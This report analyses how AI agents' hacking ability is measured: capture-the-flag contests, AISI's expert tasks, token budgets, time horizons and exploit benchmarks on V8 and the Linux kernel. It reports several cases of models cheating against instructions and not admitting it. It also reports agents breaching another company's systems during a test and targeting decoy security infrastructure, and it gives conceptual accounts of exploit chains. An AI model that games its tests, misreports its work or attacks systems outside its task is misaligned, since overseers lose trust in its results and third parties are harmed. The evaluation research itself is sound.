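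The low scores of OpenAI's models may be due more to the harness than to the models. GPT-5.3-Codex, a slightly later OpenAI model, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on the AI Security Institute's tasks. The best model in the April comparison dates from November 2025, so 59% is probably well below what current models can do.

*AICrypto*, one of two other studies that Shapira summarises, tested 17 models on cryptography. The best model answered 97.8% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 94.1% for the best human expert. On practical puzzles, the best model scored 55.3%, while the experts averaged 81.2%. This suggests that the remaining difficulty lay in setting up the calculation that exploits a weakness, rather than in knowing what the weakness was.

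*Autonomous LLM Agents and CTFs* (2026) tested agents on 30 new web puzzles. The best agents solved 19, and more elaborate designs made agents cheaper to run and more consistent but did not raise that maximum. The agent's planner identified the right type of flaw in 23 puzzles, and the agent then failed to solve only four of them. None of the agents recognised the flaws in the other seven. Recognising the flaw was therefore a bigger obstacle than exploiting it, at least on puzzles small enough that exploitation took little work.

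### The AI Security Institute's suite

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a private suite of its own, which had 95 tasks in spring 2026 and has since grown to 96. The tasks include reverse engineering, attacks on flawed encryption and writing exploits for memory errors. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines the four tiers by the experience a person would need:

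- **Technical non-expert:** a technical background, but little experience of security.
- **Apprentice:** roughly one to three years in security.
- **Practitioner:** three to ten years.
- **Expert:** more than ten years.

Models could manage apprentice tasks in 2023, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that, a year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert tasks. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

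A few weeks afterwards, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and published a new comparison for the expert tier, in which Mythos Preview had a lower score:

| Model | Success on expert tasks | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 71.4% | ±8.0 points |
| **Claude Mythos Preview** | 68.6% | ±8.7 points |
| **GPT-5.4** | 52.4% | ±9.8 points |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | 48.6% | ±10.0 points |

GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is within the margin of error, as The Decoder reports in *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Both models lead the older ones by much more, and that gap is probably not due to chance.

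Chance could easily explain the difference between Mythos Preview's two scores, since 73% and 68.6% are only about half a margin of error apart. All four scores in the table match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would fit 21 tasks with five attempts each. On that assumption, Mythos Preview succeeded 77 times in the earlier report and 72 times in the later one, a difference of five attempts, and GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times. AISI may also have changed some of the tasks or the harness between the two reports.

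A change of model version is a less likely explanation for the lower score. Epoch AI distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. AISI did later receive a newer version, but that version did better. The GPT-5.5 comparison also still listed Mythos Preview's original result on a simulated network attack, three successes in ten attempts, while the newer version succeeded six times. The 68.6% therefore probably belongs to the early version. Epoch AI concludes from a wider set of tests that the April version was much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, so the near-tie in the table does not show which company had the stronger model.

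The suite can now measure little further progress. Six of its tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. The tasks that take people longest are evidently not always the hardest for models.

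By 26 October 2026, AISI had announced no expert-tier score for a closed model newer than GPT-5.5. It had also tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. One of these, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well across all four tiers as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to be cautious about small differences between scores.

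### Agents against human teams

Live contests give agents and people the same new puzzles at the same time. In March 2025 Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, and Hack The Box held a 48-hour contest called AI vs. Humans. It had 20 puzzles, mostly in cryptography and reverse engineering. Agents could solve them on their own computers without using a remote machine.

Four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. The highest-placed agent, Alias Robotics' CAI, came 20th. Shapira calculates that this put it in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams, but the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. The second figure is more informative because it excludes teams that never started. The best agents were about as fast as the top ten human teams. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their system, whereas a participant called Imperturbable spent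 17 hours adjusting the instructions for existing agents and came 33rd.

The agents did much worse in Cyber Apocalypse, a larger contest with 62 puzzles and 8,129 human teams. CAI solved 20 puzzles and came 859th, in the top 21% of teams that solved at least one. The other three agents solved between two and five. Many of the puzzles required working with remote machines, and most developers had not prepared their agents for this, so the results reflect the limits of the harnesses as well as the models. The Decoder reports that agents had a 50% chance of solving puzzles that took the top human teams about 78 minutes, which is an early estimate of the agents' time horizon.

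Neither contest gives a clean comparison of machines with unaided people, because by 2025 many human players were using chatbots. A member of Include Security who took part in that year's contest at BSidesSF, a security conference in San Francisco, recalled seeing ChatGPT open on almost half the screens in the room. If Palisade's contests were similar, some of the human teams were also using AI.

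### People with agents

In its NeuroGrid contest in November 2025, Hack The Box tried to separate teams that used AI from teams that did not. The company republished its comparison in August 2026 with newer data, so news reports sometimes present it as a 2026 result. Of the 1,078 active teams, 120 used AI and 958 said they did not. The contest had 36 puzzles.

Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that teams with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of the others, though the ratio fell to 1.69 among the top 5% of teams. The best AI-assisted teams were three to four times as fast as their human rivals. However, the only team to solve all 36 puzzles was a human team, and the best team with AI solved 32.

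That last comparison depends on only two teams. There were also eight times as many human-only teams, so the best of them was more likely to be exceptional. The comparison shows that some experts could still solve puzzles that no AI-assisted team solved, but it is weak evidence of how much AI helps a typical team. The problem with the figures for the whole field is that teams chose whether to use AI. The gap was narrower among the top teams, which suggests that some of the 3.2-fold advantage came from differences between the teams other than their use of AI.

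According to Shapira, some of the weaker teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it because they followed the agent into repetitive or unproductive work. Stronger players could see when the agent was stuck and redirect it.

Hack The Box's 2026 contest for company teams, the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, had separate accounts for AI agents. Seventeen of the top 25 teams had one, but agent accounts submitted only 4.2% of all flags and made up 2.7% of registered accounts. AI may have contributed to more flags than that, since people could also use it from their own accounts.

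Fifteen teams solved every puzzle in 2026, compared with three in 2025 and two in 2024. The typical solution came 13.8 hours into the contest, down from 26 hours in 2024. AI agents may explain much of this, but the puzzles and the teams also changed. *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the company's warning that its findings "do not establish that AI caused teams to perform better".

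### What agents have done to the contests

The 2026 BSidesSF contest shows the change more clearly, because one of its players had also competed in 2025. That year, only the winning team came close to solving every puzzle. In 2026, 16 of 688 teams solved all 52 puzzles, and at least 25 teams solved each one. Include Security reports that the puzzles had not become much easier and that the top ten teams had automated the whole process. The company's player, competing alone, came fifth in 2025 and estimated that the same performance would have placed about 75th in 2026.

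This player did use an agent in 2026. Claude Code, on a $100-a-month subscription and with a one-line instruction to solve each puzzle, solved almost all of them, but the player still finished outside the top ten. So many teams had full marks that speed decided the order, and the leading teams had programs that detected each new puzzle, set several agents to work on it and submitted the flag as soon as it was found. The winners, Veria Labs, ran different models on the same puzzle in parallel, while another model passed useful findings between them and restarted any that got stuck.

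AI took longer to succeed at harder contests. At DEF CON in August 2025, language models helped greatly with two puzzles but were not much use on the others. In December 2025, agents could apparently solve the cryptography puzzles at hxp, another difficult contest, without human help. Players have started to call puzzles that agents can solve this way "sloppable". According to Include Security's 2026 account, agents still could not solve most puzzles in contests of this standard by themselves.

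Organisers have responded mainly by changing the puzzles. Members of a semi-retired top team called Organizers told Include Security that puzzle authors now have to anticipate what the next model will be able to do. Agents seem to do worse on puzzles that depend on the inner workings of poorly documented software, and worse still when the documentation contradicts the code. Some areas of cryptography with few published solutions have also remained difficult for them. Authors can defeat agents with puzzles that rely on guesswork, but human players dislike such puzzles.

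Giving fewer points for puzzles that more teams solve helps a little, because the puzzles that are hard for agents then determine who wins. This works only if there are enough of those puzzles. At BSidesSF in 2026, the agents solved everything except a few puzzles about finding information in public sources, and 16 teams solved those too.

Contest rules have changed less uniformly. Hack The Box labels agent accounts, and the judges of the CSAW competition required teams to submit their conversations with models. Shapira, who plays in these contests, would go further and split them into two kinds. In one, teams would openly build autonomous systems and compete on cost and reliability as well as flags. The other would ban generative AI but allow conventional tools such as debuggers. The ban would be hard to enforce online, where organisers cannot see what a player is running, and even an in-person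 contest would need monitored networks and approved software. Organisers would also have to decide whether automatic code completion counts as AI.

Players and organisers disagree about whether a contest without such a ban still measures human skill. Haris Pylarinos, the chief executive of Hack The Box, argues that human judgement and technical skill become more important as agents improve, and the concentration of agents among the company's top teams fits that view. However, Hack The Box makes its money from people who want to practise those skills. Include Security sees a shift from solving the most puzzles to deploying the best infrastructure, which favours teams that can pay for more agents. Shapira objects that teams that take programs apart by hand appear on the same scoreboard as teams that run swarms of models, although they demonstrate different abilities.

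The critics have the stronger argument about contests of easy or medium difficulty. When 16 teams solve everything and the fastest pipeline wins, the ranking mostly measures engineering and spending. Building a good pipeline also takes human skill, but employers who used to hire from the top of the BSidesSF scoreboard wanted people who could exploit a memory error, and the scoreboard no longer identifies them. The hardest contests still identified such people in early 2026, but could continue to do so only while their authors kept writing puzzles that new models failed to solve.

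## What a capture-the-flag score measures

Muse Spark 1.1 scored 92.9% on Cybench with one attempt at each puzzle and 97% with ten. Evaluators also decide how much text a model may read and write, which tools it gets and what counts as a solution, and these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two rival models.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose an agent solves a puzzle in a fraction p of its attempts. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k.

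| Average success p | At least one success in 5 attempts | At least one success in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **5%** | 23% | 40% |
| **20%** | 67% | 89% |
| **50%** | 97% | 99.9% |

An agent that fails four times out of five will probably still solve a puzzle if it gets five attempts, so its score depends on whether the test reports the average success rate or counts any puzzle solved at least once. Counting a single success suits an attacker who can retry unnoticed. The average is a better guide on a well-defended network, where the first failure may raise the alarm. AISI's 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks was an average over attempts, whereas the score of 81 out of 85 on InterCode-CTF was achieved with five attempts allowed at each puzzle.

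The formula applies to a single puzzle. Using a benchmark's average success rate as p exaggerates the benefit of retrying, because an agent solves some puzzles almost every time and others never. In the 2023 PentestGPT trials, 34% of attempts succeeded, with five attempts at each of ten machines. With p = 0.34 and k = 5, the formula predicts success on almost nine machines, but the actual number was five.

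Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern in a much larger dataset of 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. If success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% would have been unanimous.

Ten attempts can also use up to ten times as many tokens as one, so a fairer comparison holds the total constant. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, made this comparison on TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Ten short runs sharing 10 million tokens solved 72.0% of the tasks, while one long run with the same total solved 65.7%. With much smaller totals, the long run did better because none of the short runs had enough tokens to make progress.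 Splitting the tokens also helped newer models less, and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with the single long run. The study did not make this comparison for hacking puzzles.

### Token budgets and harnesses

McFadyen and colleagues looked instead at how the total token budget affects capture-the-flag scores. They had results for ten models, released between April 2025 and April 2026, on 71 tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models' scores were still rising at that limit, so even these scores are lower bounds on what the models can do.

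AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points per doubling.

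At the 50-million-token limit, the average attempt cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. But repetition adds to the expense, and at $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,500 per model.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, suggests measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose attempts that cost $2 succeed 4% of the time, attempts that cost $10 succeed 30% of the time, and attempts that cost $40 succeed 40% of the time. A success then costs $50 at the smallest budget, $33 at the middle one and $100 at the largest. Money is wasted at very small budgets because attempts stop too early, and at very large ones because agents continue with approaches that won't work. The measure helps an evaluator choose a sensible budget, but the budget with the lowest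 cost per success doesn't show the most an agent can do. This matters because an attacker determined to get into one particular system may be willing to pay $100 for a success.

Larger token budgets help newer models more than older ones. Before November 2025, most models soon lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so extra tokens did little to improve their results. A test with a small budget can therefore understate a new model's improvement over its predecessor.

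The harness also affects the score. Mayoral-Vilches reported in January 2026 that an agent's success rate on a cyber-range challenge rose from 13.3% (2 of 15 runs) to 42.9% (6 of 14) when the harness added strategic guidance, a model-written digest of a game-theoretic analysis of the attack. With so few runs, luck alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The result is suggestive, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

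### Time horizons

The percentage of puzzles solved is not very informative once a model solves nearly all of them, and percentages from different sets of puzzles are hard to compare. A time horizon instead measures ability by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published the method for software tasks in March 2025, and several groups have since applied it to hacking.

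The evaluators first need to know how long each task takes a skilled person. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its cyber tasks and uses experts' estimates for the rest. The evaluators then run the model on all the tasks and fit a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the probability of success and t is the time a human takes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. At p = 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). At p = 80%, the odds of success are four to one and the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the 80% time horizon is t = 2^((α − 1.39)/β).

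Take an invented model with α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, and measure t in minutes:

| Human time | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| **8 minutes** | 92% |
| **32 minutes** | 77% |
| **128 minutes** | 50% |
| **512 minutes** | 23% |

The agent's 50% horizon is a little over two hours, while its 80% horizon is about 26 minutes. Both numbers come from the same curve, so a horizon is hard to interpret without its success rate. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and an agent may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

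AISI estimates the trend by fitting an exponential curve to the leading models' horizons and release dates. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the 80% horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing by a factor of about 5.9 a year. The horizons of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above both trends, and in May 2026 AISI could not tell whether these models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

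The February estimate does not depend on any single model. With any one model left out, the doubling time is between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which still means at least 5.3-fold growth a year.

The scale is much less reliable at the long end, where it depends on the suite's six tasks of eight hours or more. Few people have been timed on these tasks, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview never failed any of the six, so there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate starts to fall, and the upper limit of its horizon is very uncertain.

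AISI also capped these attempts at 2.5 million tokens. The cap makes models easier to compare over time, but it shortens their measured horizons, because the tokens an agent needs grow almost in proportion to the time a human needs. An hour-long task takes millions of tokens, so the cap cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, estimates that raising the cap to 50 million tokens lengthens the leading models' 80% horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The higher cap also makes the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the preceding year.

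If the longest task in the suite still takes 12 hours, the 14-hour estimate extrapolates beyond anything AISI tested. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

Other groups estimate similar growth. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025), a self-described rough research note, found a 50% horizon of six minutes in July 2025 and a doubling time of about five months. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later tested ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of about three hours with a budget of 2 million tokens.

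However, each doubling of the horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that software tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If hacking tasks also have a range of lengths over which difficulty barely rises, a model's horizon could double several times within that range with little real improvement.

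### Flags without the intended attack

A scoring system checks only whether the flag is correct, not how the agent got it. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre at NIST, divides the resulting problems into two categories. In solution contamination, the model has access to information that gives away the answer, perhaps from its training data or a web search. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the scoring. For example, some agents crashed a server with a flood of traffic instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

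Looking up the answer is the easiest shortcut to spot in an agent's records. On Cybench, CAISI found that GPT-5 had used a solution published online to solve a puzzle in three cases, and o3 in one. It found no such cases for the other models it checked. A memorised solution is harder to detect because the agent may still go through plausible steps before giving it.

One remedy is to use new puzzles. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives contamination as the reason for rebuilding ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, with more recent flaws. *CTFusion* runs its agents on live competitions, for which no solutions exist yet. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that CTFusion's agents scored 14.4% on the reused puzzles of NYU CTF Bench and 6.3% in live contests. Harder puzzles in the live contests may explain some of this gap. In another test,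 web search raised an agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from public solutions. Search can also help legitimately, for instance by finding a tool's documentation, so not all of the increase was cheating.

Milner and colleagues' August 2026 study examined where flags come from. They ran six models on 240 puzzles from four public benchmarks. Three models were American (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) and three were Chinese (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2). The agents recovered 1,056 flags in 1,435 attempts. Two AI judges then searched the record of each attempt for the first real attack and the first appearance of the flag. People reviewed every flag that first appeared in a model's reasoning.

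| How the agent got the flag | Share of flags |
|---|---|
| **It carried out an attack that revealed the flag** | 72.9% |
| **It worked the flag out in its reasoning, without a visible attack** | 10.9% |
| **Neither** | 16.2% |

Contamination accounted for surprisingly few cases in the last group. Only 17 flags came from memory or an outside source, and the reviewers classified just one as a lucky guess. In 151 cases the flag was exposed, so the agent came across it in the puzzle's environment without carrying out an attack. An exposed flag is mainly a fault in the puzzle, and an agent that reads it has not necessarily done anything wrong.

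When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an attack, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%. These are probably percentage points, because 27% of the overall recovery rate of about 76% is about 21 points. The ranking of the models also changed. But this standard is too strict for some puzzles, since a cryptography puzzle may be meant to test whether a model can work out the flag by reasoning alone. If those flags count, about 84% of the total were legitimate.

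The sorting was fairly reliable. Security researchers who checked a sample of 92 attempts without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine" labels and 86.7% of the labels for flags that appeared without a demonstrated attack. The problem varied more between benchmarks than between models. On Cybench, 31.0% of the flags came from neither an attack nor a valid derivation, compared with 8.6% on CTFTiny, another of the four benchmarks. Removing exposed flags from the puzzles would therefore improve the accuracy of these scores more than hiding the published solutions would.

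Agents also take shortcuts that their instructions forbid. CyberScoop reports that AISI tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview for this behaviour, and all of them tried to cheat. The models did not reliably admit it when asked, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. AISI reads the records by hand before publishing a capability score and knows of no successful cheating in its published results. This gives some reassurance about cheating that a reader can recognise, but the review could miss a well-hidden shortcut.

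OpenAI tested for a more serious kind of shortcut after the Hugging Face intrusion, in which agents taking a hacking test compromised another company's systems. It gave models the hardest tasks from that test and added decoys that looked like the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra, the newer model, never did and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

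The safeguards against misuse were not blocking anything during this test, so 56% is not the rate to expect in ordinary use. Astra's result of zero is good news if the model was staying within its limits, but a model that recognised the decoys would have had the same result.

### Partial progress and wrong answers

All-or-nothing scoring can also make agents look weaker than they are. An agent that finds a way into a machine, steals a password and fails at the last step scores zero, the same as one that never finds the machine. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) introduced DeepRed, a benchmark that gives partial credit instead. They divided the published solutions to ten practice machines into checkpoints, such as identifying a service or obtaining a first foothold. One AI model summarised the record of each run, and another marked which checkpoints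 the agent had passed.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the best of ten models, passed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and the others passed between 5% and 22%. In preliminary tests no agent had obtained the final flag on any of the machines, so an ordinary score would have been zero for every model and hidden these differences. Each checkpoint counts equally, although the early ones are usually much easier, so an agent that passes 35% of them is not necessarily a third of the way to full control.

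DeepRed is a poor guide to what the best agents could do in 2026. Al-Kaswan and colleagues excluded models that cost more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. Apart from GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which dates from November 2025, the list consisted of small, cheap or older models:

- Nemotron-3 Nano 30B
- MiMo-V2 Flash
- Qwen3-Next 80B
- Grok Code Fast 1
- Nova-2 Lite
- Devstral 2512
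- MiniMax-M1
- Gemini 2.0 Flash
- Palmyra X5

None of the ten models came from Anthropic. Each run also had a limit of 60 steps, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max used 57 on average, so the limit probably ended many of its runs. A higher limit might not have helped the weaker models much, since most progress came in the first 20 steps. After that, the agents tended to repeat failed commands or start again.

Sometimes the test environment fails. Milner and colleagues describe a run in which DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the program it was supposed to examine, called the puzzle "well-known" and produced the flag anyway. In another, Claude Opus 4.8 could not reach the target and found the organisers' published solution. Neither agent earned its flag, so counting these flags overstates the agents' ability. But scoring the runs as zero treats a broken network connection as a lack of skill.

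A normal benchmark also tells the agent which system to attack. *CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) put 40 vulnerable web services on one machine and left the agents to find them. Gemini 3 Pro did best, submitting 11 of the 40 flags (27.5%) along with two wrong ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro found eight flags and GPT-5.2 found seven, and neither submitted a wrong one.

Most capture-the-flag scores ignore wrong answers, which matter a great deal in paid security work because somebody has to investigate every reported flaw. Judged by their wrong answers, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were more dependable than the winner, but there were so few flags that the difference could easily be luck.

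The experiment is less convincing as a test of whether agents can choose good targets. The harness queued every service it discovered and sent a team of agents to each in turn, so much of the choice was made before a model started work. The agents still had to decide when to give up on a service, and Rani and colleagues recorded how far the agents got with each one, from identifying it to demonstrating real damage.

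## Turning a vulnerability into a working exploit

In April 2024, Fang, Bindu and colleagues reported in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* that an agent built on GPT-4 had exploited 13 of 15 known ("one-day") vulnerabilities. Every other model they tried and two conventional vulnerability scanners failed on all 15. When the researchers withheld the public description of each flaw, the GPT-4 agent exploited only one.

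The study covered 15 cases, so its result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 60% and 98%. Many of the flaws were in web software, where exploiting a flaw may take little more effort than noticing it. The security researcher Chris Rohlf objected that people had already published exploits for many of these flaws and that the agent could search the web. The study was good evidence that an agent could act on a published description, but weak evidence that it could work out a difficult exploit on its own.

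Later tests concentrate on memory errors in large, heavily used programs, which are much harder to exploit.

### From a crash to control

Suppose a photo viewer reserves space for a 100-character title, and someone opens a photo whose title has 120 characters. A carelessly written viewer stores all 120, and the last 20 overwrite whatever came next in memory. If they overwrite the address of the program's next instruction, the program jumps to a meaningless location and the operating system shuts it down, so the viewer crashes without anyone gaining control of it.

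To get further, an attacker has to choose which part of memory the extra characters overwrite and what to write there. At first this may give control over a single neighbouring value. The attacker uses that value to reach others, until they can read and change anything in memory, and then makes the program run their own instructions.

Software makers have added protections against each of these steps. Address randomisation changes where code and data are stored each time a program starts, so an attacker who wants to redirect the program must first get it to reveal an address. Another protection puts a secret value next to important data and stops the program if the value changes. Chrome also has two sandboxes. The inner one keeps V8, which runs JavaScript from web pages, away from the rest of the program's memory. The outer one separates the part of the browser that handles web pages from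 the rest of the device.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5.4 turned a V8 crash into an exploit. The agent started with five lines of code that crashed only a version of V8 made for debugging. In the normal version that users run, they produced a harmless error message. The agent worked out the cause and found a variation that made the normal version read memory it should not have touched. It then learned where V8 stored its data, became able to read any part of the program's memory and finally ran a command it had no right to run. The researchers had switched off address randomisation and both sandboxes. With these protections on, the agent could no longer run the command.

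### The ExploitBench ladder

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, with the inner sandbox and other normal protections switched on. Like DeepRed, it gives partial credit, dividing the work into 16 flags. Brumley's company built Mayhem, the machine that won DARPA's tournament in 2016.

The agent gets a description of the flaw, the source code and the patch that repairs it, but no input that triggers it. It has 300 turns, each with some reasoning and one tool call. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, for which each model earned at least one flag at each stage, taking the best of three attempts.

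| Stage | Flags | What the agent demonstrates | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Reaching the flaw** | 2 | Its input runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| **Triggering it** | 3 | The flawed version crashes or misbehaves | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| **Control inside V8** | 4 | It can locate and forge objects, and read and write within the inner sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
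| **Control outside V8** | 5 | It can defeat address randomisation, and read and write anywhere in the program's memory | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| **Taking over** | 2 | It can redirect the program and run its own code | 18 | 1 | 0 |

Most models could reach the flaw, since the patch showed them where it was. The weaker ones failed to turn a crash into any control, while GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained control inside V8 but rarely or never escaped the sandbox. In its one success at the last stage, GPT-5.5 redirected the program but did not run its own code. It did run its own code on the same flaw when Lee and Brumley ran the model in Codex, OpenAI's harness. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 flaws.

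The other models do not seem to have failed for lack of turns, because they got stuck with widely varying numbers of turns left. In its successful attempts, Mythos Preview usually had control inside V8 within 60 turns but needed between 110 and 200 to run its own code, which shows how unevenly the difficulty is spread.

Ordinary programs check every flag, with no AI judge. To test whether an exploit can read memory, for example, the grader puts a secret random number in memory and has the exploit fetch it. The grader repeats the check three times with new numbers and a rearranged memory, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails.

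Mythos Preview's attempts cost $204 each on average, so three attempts at each of 41 flaws would cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each flaw it used to run its own code. A Google contest pays $10,000 to the first person who submits a working exploit for a V8 flaw of this kind, even if the flaw is publicly known. The model's work was already cheap by that standard, though the $1,400 excludes the human work of preparing the test.

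### ExploitGym

ExploitGym covers far more software. Wang and colleagues collected 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary ("userspace") programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but not the patch. In the main test, it has one attempt of up to two hours.

To succeed, the agent must run code that the target's security rules forbid, and prove it by retrieving a hidden flag. An AI judge then reads the record of the attempt and checks whether the agent used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags but only 157 through the intended flaw, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 but only 120 that way. In most of the other cases, the agents had come across a more useful flaw nearby. Occasionally they decided that the assigned flaw was a dead end and searched the program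 for another.

Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview attempts with a Claude model as the only judge. On a sample that people had also labelled, this judge wrongly accepted 2 of 28 exploits that used a flaw other than the intended one. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be mistakes, and it would still lead GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 came third with 54, and no other model solved more than 15.

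These scores come from tests with the standard protections switched off. Wang and colleagues then switched the protections on and repeated the tasks that each model had solved.

| | Ordinary programs | V8 | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos Preview, protections off** | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 |
| **Mythos Preview, protections on** | 25 | 17 | 3 | 45 |
| **GPT-5.5, protections off** | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 |
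| **GPT-5.5, protections on** | 10 | 3 | 8 | 21 |

The protections stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. They are still valuable against agents, but a flaw that an agent can exploit a quarter of the time is a serious problem for software on millions of machines. Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's normal safeguards on. The filters stopped 88% of the attempts before the agent had used any tools, and the rest made no progress towards an exploit.

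Mythos Preview used 44% of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench to run its own code, but only 9% of those in ExploitGym with protections on. Differences between the tests may explain the gap. ExploitBench allowed three attempts instead of one and supplied the patch, and its flaws are known or strongly suspected to allow an attacker to run code. ExploitGym includes flaws that may be impossible to exploit. Its creators told Epoch AI they think 60% to 70% of its 898 flaws allow an attacker to run code with the protections off.

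The two-hour limit was also too short for the strongest models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 ran out of time in between 24% and 36% of their attempts. In a separate test with six hours per task, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour, while Claude Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

### Later ExploitGym scores

OpenAI has since published much higher scores. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that in June 2026 the company scored GPT-5.5 at 25.95% and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version specialised for security, at 39.5%. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives those for the newest specialised models.

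| Model | ExploitGym score | Test |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.5** | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues, two hours |
| **Mythos Preview** | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues, two hours |
| **GPT-5.5** | 25.95% | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| **GPT-5.5-Cyber** | 39.5% | OpenAI, June 2026 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 30.3% | OpenAI, September 2026, no time limit |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 42.4% | OpenAI, September 2026, no time limit |
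| **GPT-5.6 Cyber** | 32.1% | OpenAI, November 2026 |
| **GPT-6 Cyber** | 48.5% | OpenAI, November 2026 |

GPT-5.5's score nearly doubled, from 13.4% in the first test to 25.95% in OpenAI's own. The set of tasks probably did not change, since 25.95% matches 233 out of 898. More time or a better harness is a more likely explanation. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's 42.4% with GPT-5.5's original score would therefore greatly exaggerate how much the models improved.

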